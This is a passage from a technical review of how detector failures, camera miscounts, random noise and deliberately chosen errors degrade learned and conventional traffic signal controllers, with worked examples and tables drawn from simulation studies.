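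Li and colleagues also ran max-pressure control on queue estimates from connected vehicles, in a simulated Abu Dhabi junction. With 10 or 20% of vehicles connected, it did worse than the junction's existing adaptive controller between midnight and 7 am, but better during the day. They explain that vehicle numbers are hard to infer from speed when traffic flows freely, and that there is more data in heavy traffic.

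A controller that detects only connected vehicles is more likely to miss a small group than a large one. If 10% of vehicles are connected, a group of three has no connected vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 12% for a group of twenty. These misses persist because a car without a transmitter will still have none in the next cycle.

### From one decision to the next queue

A simple equation links a decision to the following one. Liu, Gayah and Levin (2024), in *A Max Pressure Algorithm for Traffic Signals Considering Pedestrian Queues*, give a detailed version for a network. For a single approach it reduces to

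$$x(t+1)=x(t)-\min\{C\,S(t),\;x(t)\}+a(t)$$

where x is the number of vehicles waiting, C the number that can leave during one green, S equals 1 if the approach has green and 0 if it has red, and a is the number of new arrivals.

In the earlier example with queues of 12 and 9, suppose a green can serve 12 vehicles and three more arrive on each approach between decisions. Glare makes the first decision wrong and then disappears.

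| After decision | Waiting on A and B if the first choice is right | Waiting on A and B if the first choice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 and 9 (total 21) | 12 and 9 (total 21) |
| 1 | 3 and 12 (total 15) | 15 and 3 (total 18) |
| 2 | 6 and 3 (total 9) | 6 and 6 (total 12) |
| 3 | 3 and 6 (total 9) | 3 and 9 (total 12) |
| 4 | 6 and 3 (total 9) | 6 and 3 (total 9) |

The wrong choice leaves room for three more vehicles unused in the first green, so three extra vehicles are waiting after each of the first three decisions. If decisions are 30 seconds apart, that one wrong choice adds 270 vehicle-seconds of delay. At a busier junction the extra vehicles would wait longer, because later greens would have less spare capacity. But if each green could serve only eight vehicles, either choice would fill the first green, and the wrong choice would at first affect only which vehicles waited,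 not how many.

The example also shows why a partial undercount often corrects itself. After the wrong choice, A has 15 vehicles and B has 3. Even if glare still hid 40% of A's vehicles, A's count would almost certainly exceed 3 and A would get the next green. The glare lengthens A's queue but doesn't keep A from ever getting a green. A queue can't recover this way if its detector is dead and always reads zero.

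A flipped signal decision that lengthens a queue may also increase the error in the next count. Xie, Smith and colleagues note in *Coping with Real-World Challenges in Real-Time Urban Traffic Control* (2013) that video systems have trouble distinguishing the gaps between vehicles in heavy traffic.

To measure how much an estimation error worsens signal control over several cycles, a researcher needs to know the best possible signal plan. *Quantifying the exact impact of state estimation error on traffic signal control* (2011) computes this plan exactly with dynamic programming, which finds the best sequence of decisions. To keep the problem solvable, it uses a model in which waiting vehicles take up no road space, so it cannot represent a serious consequence of error on short streets, a queue that blocks the junction behind it.

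### From one junction to the next

Xie and colleagues designed Surtrac, a non-learned controller that has run nine junctions in Pittsburgh since June 2012. It groups approaching vehicles into jobs and searches for the order of serving them that minimises their total delay, repeating the search as new readings arrive. The roads between the nine junctions average 83 metres. If each waiting car takes up 7 metres, a lane of that length holds about twelve, so the queue of 15 in the example would extend into the junction behind.

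An error can reach the next junction through the traffic, since a wrong phase releases vehicles too early, too late or towards the wrong road. It can also spread through shared forecasts. Each Surtrac junction sends its neighbours a forecast of the groups of vehicles it will release, and an error in its queue estimate distorts the expected size and timing of those groups. Small inconsistencies between neighbours can make their schedules oscillate, so the designers added a mechanism to prevent this.

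Under max-pressure control, an error in one road's queue count affects the junctions at both ends, because each junction subtracts the queues on the roads that leave it. In the earlier numerical example, the controller chose the east–west phase, with a pressure of 9, over north–south, with 8. If detectors undercounted one of the north–south downstream queues by two, the north–south pressure would rise to 10 and the controller would choose that phase instead. The junction would then send vehicles towards a road with more traffic than the detectors had counted. At the other end of that road, the same undercount would lower the pressure of the phase that releases the queue, so a single faulty detector can both add vehicles to a queue and delay their release.

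Learned controllers that exchange observations face a similar risk. *Traffic Co-Simulation Framework Empowered by Infrastructure Camera Sensing and Reinforcement Learning* (Azfar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites tests on the RESCO benchmark by Ault and Sharon (2021), in which controllers that decided locally were more robust than coordinated ones. Coordinated control had stricter sensing requirements and didn't generalise well to all traffic conditions. However, a local controller may send traffic into a junction that has no room for it, so local control isn't the better choice everywhere.

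### Errors in the forecast

Surtrac assumes that each vehicle travels at a fixed speed v after passing the advance detector, so it predicts that the vehicle will reach the stop line L/v seconds later, where L is the distance from the detector to the stop line.

A controller that assumes a speed of 50 km/h predicts that a car detected 150 metres upstream will arrive 10.8 seconds later. At 40 km/h, the car takes 13.5 seconds. If the controller ends the green after 12 seconds, the car meets a red even though the plan allowed for it to pass. If the controller keeps the green on, nobody crosses during the 2.7 seconds between the predicted and actual arrival. In Surtrac's simulations, a lane discharges one vehicle every two seconds, so that time could have served another vehicle.

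If a driver keeps a constant speed, the timing error is

$$L\left(\frac{1}{v_{\text{actual}}}-\frac{1}{v_{\text{assumed}}}\right)$$

and grows in proportion to distance. At 600 metres the same car would be 10.8 seconds late.

To predict arrivals further ahead, the controller must also predict which way vehicles will turn. Suppose exactly ten vehicles set off towards a distant junction, and each has a 70% chance of going straight on at each junction on the way. After one junction, seven are expected to remain on the route, with a standard deviation of 21% of that number. The standard deviation rises to 32% of the expected number after two junctions and 44% after three, even though the initial count is exact.

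Forecasts from neighbouring junctions can also be wrong, because they depend on each neighbour's current schedule. Xie and colleagues describe the assumption that neighbours will try to follow these schedules as optimistic. A distant junction's schedule may change several times before the vehicles arrive.

A short planning horizon avoids much of this error but can produce choices that look good at one junction and harm the wider network. Surtrac uses a long horizon and replans continually, so it can replace most distant forecasts before it acts on them. A signal with a countdown of 20 to 60 seconds has less freedom to replan, because the controller must commit before many of the affected vehicles reach an advance detector 150 metres from the junction. A car at 50 km/h travels 280 to 830 metres during such a countdown.

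A forecast can also be wrong when the vehicle count is right. A bus that stops at the stop line to pick up passengers blocks the lane, so the queue doesn't discharge at the predicted rate. Surtrac treats a lane as blocked when the stop-line detectors remain occupied and no vehicle leaves for 12 seconds of green. It then predicts that the lane will start moving later, which may lead it to switch to another phase.

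In simulation, this strategy helped both cars and buses when buses stopped for 40 seconds. With 20-second stops, it helped cars only slightly and made bus trips longer. This may be partly because recognising the blockage takes 12 seconds, which is more than half of a 20-second stop.

### Undercounts and overcounts

Errors in opposite directions can have very different consequences, especially when they affect the length of a green. If Surtrac overestimates a queue, the green continues after the last vehicle has left. Surtrac resets the estimate to zero once the stop-line detectors have been clear for two discharge intervals, about four seconds. If Surtrac underestimates the queue, the green may end too soon, and the vehicles left behind are then missing from the estimate in later cycles too.

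Suppose Surtrac estimates a queue of 12 vehicles as 15. The four extra seconds of green delay nine vehicles on the cross street, for a total of 36 vehicle-seconds. If it estimates the queue as 9, three vehicles may have to wait through another red. With a 60-second red, that adds 180 vehicle-seconds of delay, five times as much. In practice, the delay from an underestimate is sometimes smaller, because Surtrac may extend the green for vehicles that are still arriving and clear the leftover queue as well.

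Surtrac's designers therefore concentrated on undercounts. The system updates average flow rates at the advance and stop-line detectors every 300 seconds. If the advance detectors have registered 80 vehicles for every 100 at the stop line, it divides each new advance count by 0.8, so four detected vehicles count as five. It also sets its queue estimate to the road's full capacity if detectors at both ends remain occupied while the approach has a red light.

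Xie and colleagues tested the count correction in a simulation of the Pittsburgh network in which the advance detectors missed up to half of all vehicles, with 100 runs for each error rate. Average speed fell significantly without the correction, but performance stayed close to the error-free level when it was applied. But the correction assumes that the stop-line counts are reasonably accurate. If the advance and stop-line detectors both miss 20% of vehicles, the ratio of their counts is 1 and Surtrac corrects nothing.

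Overestimating queues may even improve control. In *On the Performance of Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Cai, Hengst and colleagues (2009) estimated queues from a single loop detector, compared the estimates with observations, and examined how the errors affected control. They found that moderate overestimation could significantly improve performance, and suggested that controllers should therefore account for arriving traffic and look ahead. On this reading, the extra vehicles in the estimate stand in for real ones about to arrive, so a controller that already forecasts arrivals would presumably benefit less from overestimation.

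Chen and colleagues cite this result alongside Surtrac's tolerance of overestimation, but neither justifies adding vehicles to every count. When a controller chooses between phases, overcounting one queue is as dangerous as undercounting the other. In the example where queue A has 12 vehicles and queue B has 9, counting B as 13 changes the decision, and so does counting A as 8. Surtrac also recovers quickly from overestimates because its detectors register when the stop line is clear. A learned controller that observes only estimated queue lengths may have no such check.

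A pedestrian push button that keeps making false calls could also cause a lot of delay. At one Pittsburgh junction with about 1,800 vehicles an hour, serving a pedestrian takes 39 seconds, made up of 26 seconds of walk time and two sets of yellow and all-red intervals. About 20 vehicles arrive in that time. If the button misses a call, fewer people are affected, but a pedestrian may give up and cross against the signal.

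### Errors in the reward

If a learned controller keeps learning after installation, detector errors can gradually change its decision rule. For example, if the reward is the negative of the total queue after a decision, the queues in the table above give a reward of −15 for serving A first, which leaves 15 vehicles, and −18 for serving B first, which leaves 18. The true rewards therefore favour A.

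If the camera misses 40% of A's vehicles on average, serving A first leaves a measured queue of 1.8 on A and 12 on B, for a reward of −13.8. Serving B first leaves 9 on A and 3 on B, for a reward of −12. The measured reward is higher for serving B first, so learning would make the controller more likely to repeat the mistake. The error is persistent, so more experience does not reduce it. The controller would also keep the distorted rule for a while after a technician repaired the camera.

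Small reward errors can add up because action values include future rewards. If every reward is wrong by the same amount e, the total error in an action value is

$$e+\gamma e+\gamma^2 e+\dots=\frac{e}{1-\gamma}$$

which is 100 times e at γ = 0.99. An error that is the same for every action doesn't affect the choice between them. The damage comes from errors that depend on which phase the controller serves.

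When the reward is computed from detector counts, a stuck detector can lead the controller to neglect a lane. If the lane's count is always zero, vehicles waiting there don't reduce the reward, so the controller can learn to withhold green from them. If the count is stuck at five, the controller at first gives the lane too much green. But serving the lane never reduces the penalty for those five vehicles, so continued learning would push the controller toward neglecting it.

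Sensor errors affect other rewards differently. In the survey that Chen and colleagues cite, about 4% of papers use throughput, the number of vehicles that pass the junction, as a reward. With that reward, pulse breakup at the stop line would bias the controller towards lanes with many trucks, because the detector could count one truck as two vehicles. A reward based on each vehicle's delay omits the delay of undetected vehicles.

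Designers can prevent this corruption by ending training before installation, but the controller then can't adapt to new traffic patterns. They could instead take the reward from a separate source that doesn't share a faulty lane detector's errors, such as Bluetooth travel times. Li and colleagues describe a trial in Jerusalem that ran max-pressure control on travel times from four Bluetooth detectors, which pick up phones and in-vehicle audio systems. A reward based on such travel times would cover only vehicles with a detectable device.

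## How much performance do learned controllers lose as errors grow?

In published simulations, sensor error has raised average travel time under a learned controller by 6% to more than 100%. This increase usually grows with the share of wrong readings, but it also depends heavily on which readings are wrong and how long they stay wrong.

A loss matters most when it makes the learned controller worse than fixed-time control, which detector faults can't affect. The learned controller stays ahead until its own travel time has risen by

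$$\frac{T_{\text{fixed}}}{T_{\text{learned}}}-1$$

where T_learned is its average travel time with perfect readings. This margin is 69% in one of the experiments below and 7% in another. A controller with a 7% margin can fall behind a timetable even if it copes fairly well with faults.

### Detectors that stop reporting

In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019) simulated a four-way junction with four lanes on each approach and weekday morning traffic based on counts from a real junction. Every 10 seconds, a learned controller chose one of four phases. Its inputs for each phase were the length of the longest queue in any lane the phase served and the time since the phase was last green. With perfect readings, the average travel time was 202 seconds under the learned controller, compared with 300 under actuated control and 341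 under an optimised fixed-time plan.

A failed detector reported an empty lane. In the first scenario, a working detector had a 1% chance of failing at each time step, and a failed one had a 5% chance of recovering. On average, a detector worked for 100 steps and then stayed out of service for 20, or a sixth of the time.

A controller trained only with working detectors became very unreliable under these failures and sometimes performed extremely poorly. Rodrigues and Azevedo show this in a graph without giving averages. They do give averages for controllers apparently trained with the same failures, which should have made the failures easier to handle. Without further protection, average travel time still rose to 315 seconds when single lanes failed, worse than with actuated control, and to 355 seconds when each failure removed the queue reading for a whole phase, worse than with fixed-time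 control. The actuated controller had an advantage in this comparison because its own detectors never failed.

Rodrigues and Azevedo then made the outages ten times as long and a tenth as frequent, which left the share of time out of service unchanged. Travel time rose further, to 437 seconds, when the outages affected whole phases, more than twice the error-free figure, but fell to 259 seconds when they affected only single lanes. Long outages come with equally long spells in which everything works, and the failure of a single lane detector often does little harm because the controller uses only the longest queue for each phase. A two-hour failure of one lane detector raised travel time by 10%, and losing one phase's reading for the same period raised it by 19%.

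At a junction in a network, a bad decision can also disrupt traffic at neighbouring junctions. Shi, Devailly and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control*, trained a similar controller on a network of three junctions, then tested it with sensor failures on that network and on one with 30 junctions. They adjusted the traffic so that both networks had similar queues when the sensors worked. The failures increased delay more in the larger network. Errors spreading from junction to junction could explain this, but the controller had never trained on the larger network, which may also have made it more sensitive to the failures. Separating the two effects would require testing each network with a controller trained on it.

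Shi and colleagues also tested controllers on simulated parts of Manhattan and Luxembourg, with 75 and 22 signals. Two of them, IGRL and GNN-TSC, use neural networks that pass information along a graph of the road network. IGRL's graph includes every vehicle, while GNN-TSC works with lanes. Both trained on small artificial networks with no missing data. In the tests, each vehicle's speed and position had a 20, 40 or 60% chance of reading zero, but the controller still knew which lane the vehicle was in, so it lost much less information than it would from a failed loop detector.

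The table gives average travel time as a percentage of the fixed-time figure, so values above 100 mean that fixed-time control was better.

| City and controller | 20% missing | 40% missing | 60% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, IGRL | 52 | 62 | 67 |
| Manhattan, GNN-TSC | 52 | 68 | 72 |
| Luxembourg, IGRL | 85 | 95 | 110 |
| Luxembourg, GNN-TSC | 86 | 105 | 116 |

IGRL's travel time rose by 30% between the mildest and harshest settings in both cities. It fell behind fixed-time control only in Luxembourg, because fixed-time control was much more competitive there. The error level at which a learned controller falls behind fixed-time control in one city therefore can't be applied to another, even for the same controller and the same faults. Shi and colleagues' own design, which combines two learned rules, stayed ahead of fixed-time control in both cities.

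*HALight* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models failures that are closer to a broken lane detector. At the start of each simulated hour, each incoming lane had a fixed probability of losing its data. If it did, its counts read zero for the whole hour. One test network represents nine junctions in Xiasha, a part of Hangzhou. The next table shows average travel time in seconds for one of the learned baseline controllers, a deep Q-network with a memory of earlier readings. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

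| Lanes without data | Moderate traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 184 ± 2 | 190 ± 2 |
| 10% | 195 ± 12 | 228 ± 94 |
| 20% | 207 ± 28 | 288 ± 164 |
| 30% | 212 ± 17 | Training failed |
| 40% | Training failed | Training failed |
| Fixed-time control | 197 ± 2 | 212 ± 6 |

Unlike a naive controller, this one had the advantages of a memory and training with data missing from some lanes. A second baseline, a version of PressLight with a similar memory, did worse in moderate traffic, taking 207 seconds with data missing from 10% of lanes and 223 seconds with 20%. Its training failed at 30%. Hu and colleagues report that HALight, in which neighbouring junctions exchange messages, outperformed the baselines.

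In heavy traffic with 20% of lanes missing, a mean of 288 and a standard deviation of 164 suggest that some runs went almost normally while others ended in severe congestion. The average waiting time more than tripled, from 20 to 66 seconds. A city that installed such a controller would care about the bad runs, which the mean only partly reflects.

*MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the most severe outages. It proposes a method of repairing bad readings and, to measure the benefit, also runs several controllers without any protection on simulated networks of 12 junctions in Jinan and 16 in Hangzhou. Each junction has one sensor per direction. The 25% setting disables the western sensor, and the 50% setting disables the eastern one too, so the controller receives no data from either end of the east–west road.

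Advanced-CoLight is a learned controller that combines information from neighbouring junctions. Advanced-MPLight is another, built on a network that compares competing phases. The table compares their average travel times, in seconds, with those of a max-pressure controller when 25% and 50% of the sensors are disabled.

| Traffic data | Fixed-time | Advanced-CoLight | Advanced-MPLight | Max-pressure |
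|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1 | 428 | 343, 699 | 552, 1,046 | 352, 1,060 |
| Jinan 2 | 369 | 278, 683 | 491, 1,083 | 323, 1,210 |
| Jinan 3 | 383 | 324, 628 | 403, 1,061 | 341, 1,110 |
| Hangzhou 1 | 496 | 418, 625 | 479, 868 | 530, 1,187 |
| Hangzhou 2 | 407 | 348, 499 | 374, 634 | 410, 783 |

With one sensor in four disabled, Advanced-CoLight still beat fixed-time control on all five datasets. With two disabled, every learned controller did worse than fixed-time control on every dataset, often by a factor of two or more. Performance worsened much more than the doubling of lost data would suggest. If only the western sensor fails, traffic detected from the east can still trigger a green that serves both directions, but if the eastern sensor fails too, no reading can trigger it.

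Max-pressure control performed worst at 50% on all five datasets. A reading that is too low delays the release of a queue and draws more traffic towards it, as in the earlier example of an undercounted road, and a dead sensor continues to have this effect however long the queue grows. Advanced-CoLight may have performed better because readings from neighbouring intersections gave it some indirect information about the missing approaches, although Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

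### Cameras that miscount

All these experiments replace failed readings with zeros, but a working camera makes less uniform errors. *SynTraC* (Chen, Shirke and colleagues, 2024) uses actual image-recognition software to produce such errors. The study rendered images from four cameras at one junction in CARLA, a three-dimensional driving simulator. The software, which was trained on ordinary photographs, counted the vehicles in each lane, and controllers trained on exact counts had to use its counts instead.

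The program that did best overall, Faster R-CNN, miscounted by an average of 0.64 vehicles on a sunny day, 0.65 on a rainy day, 0.74 on a clear night and 1.02 in daytime fog. The table shows how many vehicles completed their trips in 240 seconds when four learned controllers, named after their training methods, used Faster R-CNN's counts.

| Controller | True counts | Sunny day | Rainy day | Clear night | Rainy night |
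|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 106 | 102 | 104 | 55 | 73 |
| Double deep Q-network | 93 | 88 | 97 | 62 | 63 |
| Soft actor-critic | 108 | 87 | 96 | 57 | 68 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 112 | 98 | 97 | 60 | 57 |
| Fixed-time control | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 |

All four controllers served more vehicles than fixed-time control by day, but 11 to 33% fewer at night. Results on clear nights were even worse with a second recognition program, RetinaNet, at 42 to 57 completed trips.

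Performance collapsed at night even though the average count error was only slightly larger than by day, most likely because the errors took a different form. A camera that is occasionally off by one vehicle in every lane may have the same average error as one that consistently misses a dark queue on a single approach, but the second kind of error changes many more of the controller's decisions. Chen and colleagues did not break the errors down by lane, so this explanation is a guess. They also did not run any controllers in fog, where the software's counts were least accurate.

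Chen and colleagues note that conservative Q-learning, the best controller with true counts, suffered most from the camera errors. They argue that a better policy is more sensitive to wrong information. The daytime evidence for this is mixed. With Faster R-CNN on a sunny day, completed trips fell by 13% under conservative Q-learning and by 19% under soft actor-critic. With RetinaNet, they fell by half, to 55, under conservative Q-learning, but only to 99 under soft actor-critic.

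Some miscounts appeared to improve performance. When Chen and colleagues tilted the cameras upwards, total waiting time under the deep Q-network fell from 2,600 seconds with true counts to 1,223 seconds. They explain that the tilted cameras detected fewer vehicles and that this controller happens to do better with lower counts. If so, its learned rule was far from optimal. The tests covered only three traffic patterns of four minutes each, so differences of a few vehicles in the table mean little, but a fall from 106 to 55 is too large to dismiss because the tests were short.

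Vehicles may be harder to count in real images than in rendered ones. On 100 images from a junction in Tempe, Arizona, RetinaNet miscounted by an average of 0.98 vehicles, compared with 0.66 on the simulated sunny day. Further training on the simulated images reduced the error on the Tempe images only to 0.93. The junctions also differ, which may explain part of the gap.

### Random noise

Li and colleagues also added random errors to the readings, drawing new ones at every decision. Each error is a random number multiplied by a noise scale of 3.5 or 4. The table gives average travel times in seconds at a scale of 3.5, first for Gaussian noise (which follows a bell curve) and then for uniform noise (where every value within the limits is equally likely).

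| Traffic data | Fixed-time | Advanced-CoLight | Advanced-MPLight | Max-pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1 | 428 | 317, 483 | 328, 418 | 286, 313 |
| Jinan 2 | 369 | 338, 749 | 627, 506 | 276, 302 |
| Jinan 3 | 383 | 320, 482 | 378, 497 | 269, 293 |
| Hangzhou 1 | 496 | 513, 971 | 334, 355 | 328, 356 |
| Hangzhou 2 | 407 | 496, 568 | 430, 481 | 346, 363 |

Max-pressure control, whose performance collapsed when half the sensors were dead, beat fixed-time control in all of these tests. It also beat both learned controllers, except in one case where Advanced-MPLight was ahead by less than a second. Advanced-CoLight had been the most resistant to dead sensors but lost to fixed-time control on all five datasets under uniform noise, so resistance to one kind of error is evidently a poor guide to resistance to another.

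The contrast fits the earlier two-queue example, in which a wrongly neglected queue soon got a green light unless its detector was dead. The learned controllers could recover the same way under noise, so something else must explain their losses. One possibility is that noise produced combinations of readings that never occurred in training, such as reported queues on every approach to an empty junction. A neural network can respond erratically to such inputs, whereas max-pressure control applies the same subtraction to any readings.

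The noise scale is hard to translate into vehicles, because Li and colleagues do not say what one unit of the observation stands for. If each number is a count of vehicles, as is common in this research, uniform noise at 3.5 makes a reading up to 3.5 vehicles too high or too low, with a standard deviation of 3.5/√3, or about two vehicles. Consider again the junction with queues of 12 and 9 and a rule that serves the longer one. The rule goes wrong if the errors differ by more than three vehicles in the wrong direction, which has a probability of

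$$\frac{(2\times 3.5-3)^2}{8\times 3.5^2}=\frac{16}{98}\approx 0.16$$

For Gaussian noise, Li and colleagues also don't report the standard deviation before scaling. If it were 1, the usual choice, the errors would have a standard deviation of 3.5 vehicles and the same rule would go wrong 27% of the time. Gaussian noise should then have reduced performance more than uniform noise, but it reduced it less in 14 of the 15 pairs in the table, so its actual standard deviation was probably much smaller. The gap between 317 and 483 seconds for Advanced-CoLight on Jinan 1 therefore doesn't show that the controller tolerates Gaussian errors better than uniform ones of equal size.

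These results also don't show how the loss grows from zero, because the two noise scales, 3.5 and 4, are close together. Going from 3.5 to 4 usually added only a few per cent, such as the rise from 483 to 497 seconds in the case just mentioned. Advanced-CoLight and fixed-time control must perform equally well on Jinan 1 at some level of uniform noise below 3.5, but nobody has published that level.

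Li and colleagues give no noise-free scores for Jinan or Hangzhou. As a rough substitute, we can use Advanced-CoLight's time of 282 seconds on Jinan 1 under Gaussian noise, after their method had repaired the readings. Its time with perfect readings is unlikely to be much longer. Compared with that 282 seconds, the controller took about 70% longer under the uniform noise, while fixed-time control took only about 52% longer.

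They do give noise-free scores for one other network, a set of eight junctions in Cologne, although without stating the noise scale.

| Controller | No noise | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPLight | 54.4 s | 67.5 s | 67.5 s |
| Max-pressure | 56.5 s | 66.7 s | 73.0 s |

In the Cologne tests, the learned controller lost 24% under either kind of noise, while max-pressure control lost 18% under Gaussian noise and 29% under uniform noise. The two were about equally sensitive, so the Jinan and Hangzhou results may not generalize. The Cologne tests used a different traffic simulator, and trips there are so short that a delay of a few seconds makes a large percentage difference.

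Traffic demand can matter as much as the type of noise. The three Jinan datasets use the same 12 junctions with different traffic. Under the same Gaussian noise, Advanced-MPLight averaged 328 seconds on the first dataset and 627 seconds on the second. Repeated runs with identical settings also varied widely on the second dataset, with a standard deviation of 178 seconds.

### Errors chosen to do harm

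Many random errors don't affect the controller's decision, so Li and colleagues also tested errors selected to mislead it, within the same limits as the uniform noise. One kind is meant to change the controller's choice as much as possible, and the other to minimize expected future reward. The table compares average travel times in seconds at a scale of 3.5.

| Traffic data and controller | Random uniform errors | Aimed at the choice | Aimed at the reward |
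|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1, Advanced-CoLight | 483 | 455 | 493 |
| Jinan 2, Advanced-CoLight | 749 | 564 | 344 |
| Jinan 3, Advanced-CoLight | 482 | 447 | 376 |
| Hangzhou 1, Advanced-CoLight | 971 | 752 | 507 |
| Hangzhou 2, Advanced-CoLight | 568 | 497 | 442 |
| Jinan 1, Advanced-MPLight | 418 | 339 | 348 |
| Jinan 2, Advanced-MPLight | 506 | 330 | 272 |
| Jinan 3, Advanced-MPLight | 497 | 442 | 424 |
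| Hangzhou 1, Advanced-MPLight | 355 | 309 | 320 |
| Hangzhou 2, Advanced-MPLight | 481 | 433 | 425 |

The selected errors reduced performance less than random ones in 19 of 20 comparisons. The difference in the other comparison, 493 against 483 seconds, is well within the variation between runs.

The malicious errors tested were clearly not the worst possible, because the worst set of errors within a limit must do at least as much damage as a random set within the same limit. Part of the reason may be that they target single decisions. Changing a decision does little harm if the two phases were nearly equal, and errors chosen to lower an estimated reward may do little harm if the estimate is poor. The results therefore give only a lower bound on the damage that a capable attacker could do, and the true figure could be much higher. Li and colleagues did not test max-pressure control against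 selected errors, so its advantage under random noise may not extend to them.

False reports from connected vehicles are a more concrete concern. Li and colleagues cite *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) and a 2021 follow-up as evidence that attackers can use such reports to manipulate signal decisions and cause congestion. A false report can have a large effect when few vehicles are connected. If a controller assumes that one vehicle in ten is connected, it counts each report as about ten vehicles, so a false one adds about ten vehicles that don't exist. Unlike random noise, false reports can also persist and always favour the same approach.

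Sensor errors mainly reduce efficiency. An agency can limit the loss by checking sensor reports against an independent detector, such as a loop at the stop line, and by running software that flags implausible traffic data before the controller uses it.

### Where conventional control takes over

The next table lists each learned controller's initial margin over fixed-time control and the error level at which it fell behind. Where a study tested only a few error levels, this crossover point is a linear interpolation between the two nearest results.

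| Experiment | Margin over fixed-time control | Where fixed-time control became better |
|---|---|---|
| Rodrigues and Azevedo, one junction | 69% | Queue readings for whole phases missing a sixth of the time |
| Hu and colleagues, deep Q-network, moderate traffic | 7% | About 11% of lanes missing |
| Hu and colleagues, deep Q-network, heavy traffic | 12% | About 6% of lanes missing |
| Shi and colleagues, GNN-TSC in Luxembourg | Not published | About 35% of vehicle data missing |
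| Shi and colleagues, IGRL in Luxembourg | Not published | About 46% of vehicle data missing |
| Shi and colleagues, both controllers in Manhattan | Not published | Above 60%, if at all |
| Chen and colleagues, four controllers | 10 to 81% | At night |
| Li and colleagues, Advanced-CoLight | Not published | Between one and two of four sensors missing |

Hu and colleagues' figures are the most worrying for a real junction. In the earlier repair example, a detector that took six months to repair was out of service 9% of the time, which is between their two crossover points. With one-week repairs, the share was far below both. Their controller is vulnerable mainly because its margin is small, since its travel time rose by only 6% when data from a tenth of the lanes went missing in moderate traffic.

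Fixed-time control is also a weak baseline in some of these tests. On Jinan 1, travel time was 428 seconds under fixed-time control and 313 under max-pressure control, even with uniform noise, so a learned controller can beat fixed-time control there and still do worse than max-pressure. Most streets with detectors already have actuated control, but of these five studies only Rodrigues and Azevedo tested it, and they used the simulator's default settings. Better settings would have lowered its travel time and moved the crossover to a smaller error.

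Several studies also didn't apply the errors to the conventional rules. Chen and colleagues gave max-pressure control the true vehicle counts in every condition, so nobody knows whether max-pressure control would have served more vehicles than the learned controllers on a dark night. Shi and colleagues treated missing speeds as having no effect on a simple rule that compares stopped and moving vehicles, although that rule needs some measure of speed to tell which vehicles are moving.

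The simulated errors only partly match street conditions. Every outage in these studies hides vehicles from the controller. None of the five studies tests a detector that is stuck on or a camera that places constant calls in fog, both of which report vehicles that aren't there. In the street tests, bad weather usually added more false calls than missed ones. The uniform noise in the MDRC benchmark does create false vehicles, but it draws new random errors at every decision, whereas false calls on the street often persist.

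Li and colleagues average travel time over one hour of simulation. Once queues are growing without limit, a longer run would give a higher average, so the figure of 1,060 seconds under max-pressure control covers only the first hour of a breakdown and could understate the delay over a whole day. Real drivers might also turn off to avoid the queue, which would reduce delay at the junction but move some of it to streets outside the simulated network.

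## Which training and design choices make a controller tolerate errors?

A learned controller usually tolerates detector faults much better if it was trained on similar faults. Inputs that don't depend on detectors, messages from neighbouring junctions and a memory of earlier readings can also help. Most of these ideas appeared in traffic signal research between 2019 and 2023, and newer studies have extended them to larger networks. The gains in simulation are often large, but some methods make control worse when the sensors work, and few studies have tested a controller on errors it wasn't trained on.

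### Inputs that survive a dead detector

Rodrigues and Azevedo limited the effect of a single detector failure by giving their controller only the longest queue for each phase. Suppose a phase serves lanes with 9, 7, 6 and 2 vehicles. If the detector on the longest queue fails, the input falls from 9 to 7, whereas a controller with a separate input for each lane would receive a 0 instead of a 9. If detectors are out a sixth of the time and fail independently, all four read zero together about once in 1,300 observations.

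In Rodrigues and Azevedo's tests, average travel time was 222 seconds when single lanes failed and 286 seconds when a failure removed the combined reading for a phase. They take this as support for using the longest queue, but losing a combined reading removes more information than losing a single lane. A fair test would need a controller that receives every lane separately, and they did not run such a test.

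Using the longest queue also has drawbacks. Even with perfect detectors, a phase with one long queue looks the same as a phase with four. The rule also doesn't protect against false vehicles. If one lane's count is stuck at 15, the input for its phase can never fall below 15.

The controller's other input, the time since each phase last had a green, comes from the signal's own clock, so a detector fault can't corrupt it. If dead detectors make an approach look empty, the controller can still learn to give it a green after enough time has passed. In principle, this prevents the worst outcome, a queue that never gets a green. Rodrigues and Azevedo did not test a version without this input, so its contribution is unknown.

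### Training with failures and dropout

Rodrigues and Azevedo generated their bursts of failure with a two-state Markov process, in which a detector's chance of failing or recovering depends only on whether it is working now. A designer can adjust the two probabilities to set total downtime and average outage length separately.

Training with such failures was not always enough by itself. Much of the remaining improvement came from dropout, a standard technique. It switches off a random selection of a neural network's units at each training step, so the network can't depend on any single unit and has to base its decisions on several combinations of inputs. After training, all units stay on. The table shows average travel times in seconds.

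| Failures | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Single lanes, short outages | 315 | 222 |
| Single lanes, long outages | 259 | 233 |
| Whole phases, short outages | 355 | 286 |
| Whole phases, long outages | 437 | 281 |
| One lane for two hours | 223 | 215 |
| One phase for two hours | 241 | 234 |

Without failures, the learned controller took 202 seconds, compared with 300 for actuated control. Dropout recovered between 17 and 82% of the time lost to failures and increased the number of scenarios in which the learned controller beat actuated control from three to all six. With dropout, its lead was still narrow when whole phases failed, and individual runs varied widely.

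Dropout seems to reduce performance little. Rodrigues and Azevedo report that controllers with and without it performed similarly when all detectors worked. They do not report how a controller trained with failures performs without any, so any loss in performance from failure training itself remains unknown. They apparently also trained and tested the controllers on the same failure scenario. Even the longer outages lasted only 200 steps on average, much less than the week or more that repairing a real detector can take.

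### Noise in training and its price

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2020), Tan, Sharma and Sarkar measured how much performance a controller loses from this kind of training when its sensors work. They simulated one four-way junction with heavy north–south traffic and light east–west traffic. They trained one set of controllers on exact queue lengths and another on queue lengths with a random error added at every reading. The errors were whole numbers drawn from a bell curve and rarely exceeded five vehicles in either direction. No count could fall below zero.

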